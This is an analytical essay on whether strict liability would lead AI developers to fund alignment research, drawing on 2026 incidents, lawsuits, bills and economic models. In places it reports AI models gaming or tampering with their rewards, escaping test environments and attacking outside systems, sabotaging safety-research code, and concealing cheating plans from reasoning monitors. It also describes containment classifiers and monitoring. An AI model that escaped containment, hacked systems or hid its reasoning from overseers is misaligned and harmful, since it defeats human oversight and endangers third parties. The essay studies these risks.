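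Customers had nothing to do with these incidents, so restricted access and contract terms would not have prevented them. The remaining options were to contain the models better or make them less inclined to break out, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did some of each.

OpenAI stopped frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In the meantime, it isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring. OpenAI said meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a figure.

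OpenAI also said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and working to reduce the ways in which models exploit flawed rewards. It then built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, so most of that research probably began before the incident. A few weeks later, according to KTVU, the company halted the rollout of Astra's successor over concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

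OpenAI also reported that, in retrospective testing, the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company could have avoided the harm by applying those safeguards more widely, without any alignment research. A developer that only wanted to avoid paying for another such incident would have had little reason to do more.

Anthropic's first steps were much the same. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier training, then added a classifier that stops a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check that their test environments were sealed. The post says that containment doesn't address why the models acted as they did. Anthropic's preliminary explanation was that some models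 had convinced themselves that the real internet was a simulation, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It began using interpretability and other methods to find out how far this was true.

In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added new tests, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Such testing is alignment research in the broad sense, and the incidents clearly prompted some of it. But the companies could install classifiers and seal test environments within weeks, while questions about the models' behaviour remained open months later.

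The staff moves are harder to interpret because neither report of them shows how many people went to alignment research. In an effort that began in April, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, mostly before the July incidents. Researchers also rotated into safeguards and security work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported a separate move at the end of November. Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

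The incidents are also a poor test of liability, because no strict liability rule for AI applied and the companies had other reasons to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House about its plans to delay Astra. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company's earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that it had not begun checking its records until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the November delay. Anthropic had gone public that month, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company trying to satisfy both its safety commitments and its investors. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but nobody can separate its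 effect from that of the other pressures.

### What developers spend now

Whether $20 million is a lot to ask for alignment research depends on what developers already spend on it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its alignment research budget, so outsiders must rely on figures for computing power and staff.

In the best-known pledge, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had turned down its requests for much smaller amounts. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI spent.

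An outside estimate, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety in 2025 at about 600 worldwide, including those at the developers. The transfer of more than 100 Anthropic employees in late 2026 looks large by comparison, even if many of them went to security.

Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides the most direct figure. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's estimate of its own work over about a week, and safety work may include more than alignment research. But the period ended just before Anthropic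 began looking for incidents in its own records, so the figure gives a rough baseline for judging any later increase.

Turning the 6% into dollars requires a guess. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went to serving customers, and the 6% applies only to the part used for research and development. If that part was between a quarter and three quarters of the total, and July's 6% share held all quarter, safety work used roughly $150 million to $450 million of computing in those three months. The $20 million programme would then equal between four days and two weeks of that safety spending. If liability raised safety work by 15%, the average effect on all research in Viscusi and Moore's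 sample, Anthropic's share would rise from 6% to about 7%.

At this scale, a developer deciding whether to fund research may care more about computing power than salaries. Every chip it gives to safety is one it can't use to serve customers or develop a stronger model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice for a regulator who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the service customers lose and the delay to each new capability. Taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers will gain once the most capable models arrive.

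In one version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and shifting more computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. The model also has a regulator making the choice, whereas a liable developer would weigh lost revenue against its own expected damages and ignore any harm it didn't expect to pay for.

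### Research that pays for itself

Developers already have a commercial reason to fund some alignment research, because a model that does what its users intend is easier to sell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, showed that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human judgements to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

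A liable developer might therefore have funded some of its research even without strict liability. If the $20 million programme would also bring in $25 million of extra profit, the developer would fund it under any liability rule. If it would bring in only $5 million, the other $15 million would have to come from lower expected damages. The expected saving of $50 million would easily cover that, but the saving from research aimed at rarer harms would often be too small.

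Customers notice a model that invents facts, flatters them or leaks private information, and will pay for one that does these things less often. They're less likely to notice a model that would seek power in some unusual situation, and they may not care much if the harm falls on strangers. Liability should therefore increase research most on dangers to third parties.

The division isn't always clear, because the same flaw can hurt both customers and strangers. Models learn to cheat when they can earn a reward in training without doing the task, and a customer who pays for working software doesn't want a model that fools its tests. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and in that time flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as cheating or broken instructions.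 To see what happens without such checks, it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic found less severe misbehaviour in its released models, and doesn't claim that cheating explains every incident. But the experiment suggests that research a company would fund to improve its product can also protect strangers.

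### Cheaper research

AI systems may soon make alignment research much cheaper. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost by using a weak teacher. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But their best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, and Anthropic had picked a problem that was unusually easy to score.

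A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five agents to ten known problems, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The agents also outscored the best human proposals on all seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas. The humans had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

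The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for the human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips used for training. The human ideas cost at most $33,600, or $4,800 for each of the seven problems. The agents are clearly cheaper, but by a smaller ratio than the hourly rates, because they try many more things. In a further test, an agent spent 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that the agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much better than the failure in April, though it comes from the company's own tests of the same ten problems.

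Automation could make more research worth funding by lowering its cost. If the programme in the running example cost $5 million instead of $20 million, the developer would fund it even if it put the chance of harm at only 0.2%, rather than the 0.8% needed before. But automation also makes the substitutes cheaper. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and agents that can invent training methods can presumably improve filters and monitors too. Automation therefore makes research a better buy relative to containment only if the cost of research falls faster than the cost of containment.

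Automating alignment research may save a developer money on problems with good tests, which are often problems customers already notice. For problems without good tests, the savings may not be real. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors detect, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A developer might then release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed the research had made the model safe. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to have people check the work, but careful checking could use up much of the money that automation saved.

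## Which harms reach court and which research they pay for

In the running example, the developer pays for all of the $5 billion harm. In practice, it would pay only for litigable harm, meaning harm that an identifiable victim can prove, trace to a developer and recover for in court. It would have no financial reason to prevent other harm. If the most dangerous failures are also the hardest to sue over, strict liability could lead developers to fund a lot of research but still neglect those failures.

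### From harm to paid claim

A developer pays for a harm only if the victim notices it, learns that AI was involved, identifies which model it was and shows that the model caused her loss. A court also has to recognise that kind of loss, and the claim has to be worth bringing.

Many victims of AI-assisted fraud will never notice that they have a claim. Even an organisation with its own security staff may first hear of a break-in from the developer responsible. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" after its agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026. A potential plaintiff can learn from such a notice whom to sue, so a liable developer has some reason not to search its own records thoroughly. But in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents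 and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

Harm is harder to trace when several companies stand between the model and the victim. One may have trained the model, another built it into an agent, and a third given the agent passwords and a task. Experts at a Washington discussion that Keith (2026) covered in *Panel* also raised the case of an open-source model that several parties have modified.

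Even under strict liability, the victim must prove causation. Her case weakens if a criminal used the model, because courts tend to hold that misuse the defendant could not have foreseen breaks the causal link between its conduct and the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and they expect states to differ in how they treat AI developers.

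Some harms have no obvious plaintiff, such as election interference and the pressure that one developer puts on others to hurry. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices could spread to its competitors. Suppose a developer skips two months of testing and a rival does the same to keep up. Anyone the rival's model then injures can sue the rival, but has no realistic claim against the first developer. Lawsuits over very large harms face a separate obstacle, because judges sometimes cut off liability that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate".

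A harm can also be spread so thinly that no single victim would hire a lawyer, as when an AI system costs ten million people $30 each, or $300 million in total. A class action can help, though less so if the victims live in many countries. Most viable claims are settled before judgment. The developer still pays, but if the terms are secret, other victims may not learn that they have a claim.

These losses compound. If each of five steps excludes a fifth of the remaining harm, the developer pays for only about a third of the total (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). No one knows the real proportions for AI, but a developer could escape liability for only a small share of the harm at each step and still avoid paying for most of it.

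### Two programmes competing for money

Suppose the developer would pay claims for 30% of the harm in the running example. The research programme still prevents $50 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $15 million. Now suppose that a second $20 million programme would halve $60 million of everyday losses, and that victims recover 80% of such losses.

| | Disaster programme | Everyday programme |
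|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $50 million | $30 million |
| Share that victims recover | 30% | 80% |
| Saving to the developer | $15 million | $24 million |
| Developer's net gain | −$5 million | $4 million |
| Society's net gain | $30 million | $10 million |

The developer funds the everyday programme and drops the one worth three times as much to society. It would fund both if victims of the disaster could expect to recover more than 40% of their losses.

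Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks and pays well for those, the worker may neglect the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage is sometimes better than a bonus tied to the measurable part of the job. Damages act like such a bonus, because a developer that prevents litigable harm avoids paying them.

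Their result depends on the tasks competing for the same limited attention. A developer that can always hire another team decides on each programme separately, so it rejects the disaster programme only because that programme loses money. But experienced alignment researchers and computing power are scarce. Suppose the developer has one team that could do either job. Its managers value the disaster programme at $25 million, for reasons such as reputation or conviction, and the everyday programme at $18 million. Without liability, the team works on the disaster programme. Liability adds $15 million to the value of the disaster programme and $24 million to the value of the everyday one, bringing them to $40 million and $42 million. The team switches to the everyday programme, and society loses $20 million of prevented harm. In this case liability makes research on the disaster less likely, even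 though it makes that research more valuable to the developer.

Weakening liability for everyday harms would be the equivalent of a fixed wage, but it would hurt the victims. Making disasters easier to sue over would be better. In this example, raising the recovered share from 30% to 35% would be enough to keep the team where it was.

Some research also affects how much victims recover. An interpretability tool that shows why an agent acted as it did would help the developer's engineers, but it could also help a plaintiff prove causation. If it raised the recovered share from 30% to 40%, it would add $10 million to the developer's expected damages. Under strict liability, evidence of carelessness matters less but evidence of causation matters just as much, so a developer might still prefer not to have the tool. This is awkward for Weil, because interpretability is one of the fields he most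 wants liability to support.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm involve some of the alleged AI harms that are easiest to litigate. Relatives know about a death, the conversation log shows which model was used and what it wrote, and the law recognises wrongful death as a loss. The main dispute is usually over causation.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The same day, the company announced changes to its models for minors and a notice after an hour's use. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats as a sign that courts are starting to regard AI systems as products. That October, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations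 with its chatbots and fund a new non-profit, the AI Safety Lab. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint relied on chat logs that, they said, showed ChatGPT validating his most self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. In October it reported that, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, it had cut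 unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, by its own measurements. In December it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health.

Families then filed four wrongful death cases against OpenAI in November 2025, and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a later claim by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT led their son from Stoic philosophy towards the idea of death as freedom, and that it alerted nobody after he raised suicide 23 days before he died. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) says that the family wants damages, and restrictions on children's access until an independent party verifies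 that ChatGPT is safe. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, filed two more suits at the same time. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in those cases say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

Some of the lawsuits already concern victims who were not users and were in the position of the neighbour in the factory fire. A man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself, and the resulting lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is suing because the accused gunman had discussed his plans with the chatbot.

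The lawsuits probably hastened some of the new features. OpenAI announced its parental controls within a week of the Raines' complaint, after years of offering ChatGPT without them. But the complaint also brought intense publicity, and the effect of that publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the legal claim. Before Character.AI restricted minors, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and senators had proposed banning them for children. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Meta tightened its chatbot rules for teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation and criticism from senators, which suggests that developers will make such changes even when a lawsuit doesn't prompt them.

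The evidence that the lawsuits led OpenAI to fund research is weaker. OpenAI was already working on flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. The $2 million in grants came after the lawsuits and dealt with the same subject, so it is plausible that the lawsuits prompted them, but the sum is only a tenth of the cost of the research programme in the running example. Parental controls and age limits only restrict access, whereas improving the model's answers in sensitive conversations required work on the model itself. Those improvements are the best candidate for alignment research that the lawsuits encouraged.

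The cases also don't show that courts would make developers pay the right amount for everyday harm. A suicide usually has several causes, and a jury could blame a chatbot for a death that would have happened anyway. If enough juries did, developers would pay for more harm than they caused in this area, and would move still more research towards it.

### When one kind of research serves both

Weil doubts that liability would produce only research on everyday harms. The best argument for his view is that the same tendencies may cause both everyday harms and much larger ones. A model that flatters a distressed teenager tells him what he wants to hear, and a model that hides a failed safety test from its developer may be doing something similar. An agent that exceeds its instructions while booking a flight might also exceed them while running a power station. If a single technique corrected such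 a tendency in every setting, liability for small harms would in effect also fund protection against large ones.

In the example above, the everyday programme prevents $30 million of expected harm and the disaster programme prevents $50 million. The overlap between them would be enough to close this gap if the everyday programme also cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1.6%, preventing another $20 million of expected harm. That is two fifths of the reduction that the disaster programme would achieve.

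Experiments give some support to the idea that the tendencies are connected. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattering users about their political views. The model went on to rewrite the code that calculated its own reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but nobody had trained it to do that. When the researchers trained the model not to game the earlier tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop.

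A later Anthropic experiment is more discouraging for anyone relying on chatbot lawsuits to motivate alignment research. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), taught a model about ways of cheating and then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. The model began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks, and in 12% of test runs it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. A developer that judged the training by the kind of conversations that end up in court could have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

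In the same experiment, safety training on a wider range of situations did work, as did preventing the cheating. Developers already have a commercial reason to prevent cheating. Lawsuits over agents would also give them a reason to include agents in their safety training, which lawsuits over chatbots do not.

Research that responds to litigation could make a dangerous model harder to detect. Plaintiffs rely on transcripts, so a developer gains from training its models to produce transcripts that look harmless. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed the danger of this in 2025 by penalising a model when its written reasoning included plans to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its plans. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for harm its model caused only if somebody could trace the harm to the model, and a harmless-looking transcript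 would make that harder.

The overlap also depends on which everyday problem a developer studies. A method that keeps safeguards reliable through a very long conversation might help control an agent, since agents can work for hours on one task, but nobody has shown that it would. A method for guessing users' ages is unlikely to help. Under liability, a developer gains from either method only through the claims it prevents, so it might well choose the age check if that were cheaper.

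### Whose harm the laws and bills would price

Legislators can change these incentives by deciding which victims may sue and what they must prove. American politicians increasingly make a version of Weil's argument. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley predicted liable companies would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making AI creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. Liability proposals differ widely in the harms they cover.

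| Measure | Harm covered | What a victim must show about the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Conduct by an AI system that would be a tort if a person did it | No fault, if neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have foreseen the conduct | Bill, 2025 |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damaged reputation, psychological anguish | Depends on the claim: negligence, strict liability or warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
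| Hawley–Murphy AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | It lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or had reason to know the agent could hack | Announced October 2026, still a proposal in mid-November |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by AI agents, including hacking | No fault | Draft, October 2026, still a proposal in mid-November |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would limit liability for disasters | Intent, recklessness or failure to publish safety reports | Bill, spring 2026 |
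| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, including psychological injury, and loss of private property or data | A defect, which courts may sometimes presume | Applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Of these six, only the EU directive had clearly become law by December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it fits the chatbot cases well. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property used solely for business. The neighbour in the factory fire could therefore claim for her house, but a company could not claim for servers that an agent had damaged. The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Individual countries may remove this defence. Where they keep it, developers have less incentive to look for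 unknown dangers, because a developer that discovers one and publishes it may lose the defence for its next model.

In cases of wrongs such as fraud, the victim normally has to prove what the defendant was thinking. Weil explains that under the Rhode Island bill, if a jury would infer a certain intention from a person's conduct, the court would presume that an AI system that acted the same way had the same intention, unless the developer could rebut it. He has warned that without a rule like this, an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a person and nobody would be liable.

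Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is much broader. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would also bar enforcement of contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to show that a safer one existed. This matters for research because a developer could no longer defend such a design by pointing out that nobody had invented a solution. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, has a similar provision. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the Act would also let courts infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of what had gone wrong inside the model. Both proposals would help everyday victims most, since they are the ones who can usually get far enough in court to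 argue about defects.

Hawley's bill, written with Senator Chris Murphy, is less likely to produce new research than his prediction implies. It would apply American hacking law to companies that run AI agents and make developers liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That is essentially a negligence test, which a developer could probably pass with better containment. The bill does cover a kind of behaviour that could lead to a disaster. It also covers dangers the developer had "reason to know" about, so refusing to test would be less useful as a defence.

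Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to Weil's proposal because it would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Summaries differ on its reach. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among bills on hacking, while Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes it as helping anyone harmed by AI systems. The wider version would encourage more research, but either would give developers a reason to study why agents exceed their instructions.

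The Illinois bill would push research the other way. As Wired reported when OpenAI backed it, the bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If the $5 billion harm in the running example consisted of property damage, the disaster programme would save a careful developer nothing, while the everyday programme would still save it $24 million. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, by contrast, would impose strict liability only for disasters. The institute argues that victims cannot prove fault when the developer holds the evidence about a model's design and training. Under its bill, they would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to trace the disaster to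 a model.

Congress may not settle the matter soon. Any bill it has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, while a Republican president who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation remains in office. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that a group of business leaders has asked the new Congress for liability rules and compulsory incident reporting. Reporting would complement liability because it could help victims who would otherwise never learn that AI had harmed them. In September, senators were negotiating a duty of care limited to catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would override state AI laws, which might include bills like Rhode Island's.

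Public officials could bring some claims that no individual would. The AI LEAD Act would allow suits by federal and state attorneys general, as well as by individuals and groups of victims, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Suits by attorneys general could make developers pay for losses spread thinly over millions of people. The Hawley–Murphy bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop an agent from hacking, which would protect future victims but not make the developer compensate past ones. Neither approach would make a developer pay for the pressure its early release puts on competitors, since a court would have to decide how much less testing those competitors did because of it.

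## Research that rivals can use for free

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its own systems cause, but it doesn't reward the developer for harm that its research prevents at other companies. If one developer finds a way to train deception out of a model and publishes it, its competitors can start using the method within weeks. This lowers their expected damages too, but the developer that paid for the research benefits only from the reduction in its own.

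Economists call a research finding that rivals can use for free a public good, because one company can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude those who haven't paid. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why markets produce too little research. Sharing a finding costs almost nothing, so once it exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free. But then nobody earns back the cost of discovering it. A company that keeps the finding secret or charges for it may recover that cost, but others will use the finding less than they should.

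Selling a finding is also hard. A buyer can't tell what it is worth until he has seen it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. The first buyer can copy it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Patents help only partly. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat, and another inventor reads the result and tries related metals. In principle he should pay for the information too, but no workable patent law could make him. Arrow therefore expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, which is useful mainly as a starting point for other research. Much interpretability research is like this, since learning how a model represents a concept doesn't prevent harm until somebody builds a tool that uses it.

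### Four developers and one programme

Suppose four developers each have a system with the risk in the running example, a 2% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. A $120 million research programme would halve that risk for any developer that knew the results, and all four would learn them whoever paid. Each developer would save $50 million in expected damages, so the programme is worth $200 million to the four together, but none of them will spend $120 million alone to save $50 million.

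If the developers split the cost equally, each pays $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead. This table shows what happens if some refuse to pay and the programme still goes ahead.

| Developers paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $30 million | $20 million | None refuse |
| 3 | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $60 million | −$10 million | $50 million |
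| 1 | $120 million | −$70 million | $50 million |

A developer gains $50 million by refusing to pay, compared with $20 million by paying, if the other three continue the programme without it. If two developers refuse, the other two would lose money by continuing, so the programme ends.

The four developers could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless everybody does. A developer that refused would then miss out on a $20 million gain. But the others may not hold to that contract, because if one developer refused, the remaining three could still gain $10 million each by signing a new one without it. A more expensive programme might be easier to agree on. At $160 million, four developers would pay $40 million each and still gain $10 million each. Three would have to pay more than $53 million each, so they would abandon the programme. Every developer would therefore know that the programme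 depended on its own contribution.

The original $20 million programme has a milder version of the problem. Any of the four developers would fund it alone if it had to, but each would rather let another pay. A developer that pays is sure of a $30 million net gain, while one that waits gains $50 million if at least one of the others pays. If all four must decide at once and reason alike, the two choices are equally attractive when each developer has about a 26% chance of paying. There is then a 29% chance that nobody pays, whereas a developer with no rivals would certainly fund the programme. Real companies can watch each other and change their minds, so the more likely result is that funding is delayed.

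The problem is smaller if one developer is much larger than the rest. A developer that could use the results in three such systems would save $150 million, which is more than the $120 million cost of the programme. It would therefore fund the research by itself, even though its smaller competitors would benefit without paying.

### What economic models of spillovers add

In 2008, Endres and colleagues studied whether liability law leads polluters to develop better pollution control when one firm's research also helps others. They found that firms choose the socially best technology and level of pollution only under very restrictive conditions, and that these spillovers distort the incentive to innovate.

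The follow-up by Endres and colleagues on research subsidies sets out how the distortion works. The quality of firm 1's technology is

T₁ = r₁ + αr₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the amounts of research the two firms do, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much one firm's research helps the other. A planner would want firm 1 to keep doing research until one more unit cost as much as its benefit to firm 1 plus α times the benefit to firm 2 of an equal improvement in its technology. A strictly liable firm pays for all the damage it causes, so it pollutes the right amount for the technology it has. But it stops its research too early, because it ignores the benefit to the other firm. A subsidy equal to that missing benefit corrects the mistake.

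With more firms, a larger share of the benefit from a developer's research goes to its rivals. If there are four identical developers and α is 0.5, research worth $1 to the developer that does it is worth $1.50 in total to the other three, so the subsidy would have to cover 60% of the research cost. If α were 1, it would have to cover 75%. Endres and colleagues give a numerical example with four firms and an α of only 0.003, where the best subsidies are between about 0.5% and 1.4% of research costs. Published alignment methods presumably have a much higher α.

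In the 2008 model, spillovers distort research less under negligence than under strict liability, provided the standard of care is close enough to the best level achievable when firms do too little research. This is probably because a strictly liable firm with poor technology can pollute more and pay the damages, whereas a firm that has to meet a fixed standard cannot. But courts would struggle to choose such a standard for AI. Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2015), in *Environmental liability law and R&D subsidies*, found that strict liability tends to do better when firms have different research costs and the government has to treat them all alike. When the government could tailor its terms to each kind of firm, negligence looked better in their examples. Courts are unlikely to set a separate standard for each developer's research costs, so the result for uniform treatment seems more relevant.

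The missing benefit carries over directly to frontier AI, since a handful of companies train similar models and can use each other's methods. Other features carry over less well. In the subsidy model, research always works, the government knows how much of it spills over, and the firms don't compete for customers. Endres and Friehe did model two competitors, and found that under strict liability each firm invests more or less depending on how its rival will react, a familiar pattern in industrial economics.

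Competition could also make developers more secretive under strict liability. Without strict liability, a developer loses little commercially by giving away a technique for preventing harm to strangers. Under strict liability, a technique that saves $50 million in expected damages becomes a cost advantage, and a developer that publishes it lets its rivals cut their prices. If all four developers kept their results secret and ran the same $20 million programme, they would spend $80 million on research that could have been done once for $20 million. However, no developer would delay its own research in the hope that a rival would pay for it instead.

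A developer could also sell its results. *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law* (Endres and Friehe, 2011) finds that polluters have the socially best incentive to share better technology under strict liability and too little incentive under negligence, at least if the technology lowers the marginal cost of cutting pollution. A strictly liable buyer should be willing to pay up to the amount the results would save it in damages. If one developer ran the $120 million programme and sold the results to three rivals for $30 million each, it would bear only $30 million itself. Arrow's difficulties with selling information would still apply, though they might be smaller for a package that included software, updates and help from the seller's engineers.

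### Fewer parties to bring together

Trout accepts that safety research is a public good but argues that liability makes it much easier to get the research funded. Without liability, the gains go to the people AI might otherwise harm. If the $200 million of prevented harm were spread over 100 million people, each would gain $2, and nobody could organise them to fund the research. Once developers have to pay for the harm, the same $200 million gain goes to four companies, which are few enough to negotiate with each other directly.

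Trout is right that four companies are easier to organise than 100 million people, but his argument assumes that the developers would pay for most of the harm. He favours making them strictly and exclusively liable, and charging them fees for the largest risks. With ordinary lawsuits, victims of a disaster might recover only 30% of their losses. The $120 million programme would then save the four developers $15 million each, or $60 million in total, so they would not fund it even if they cooperated perfectly. They would gain from funding it together only if victims recovered more than 60%. A foreign company beyond the reach of the courts would have no reason to contribute, though it could still read the results. Weil admits that tort law alone can't solve such problems of international coordination.

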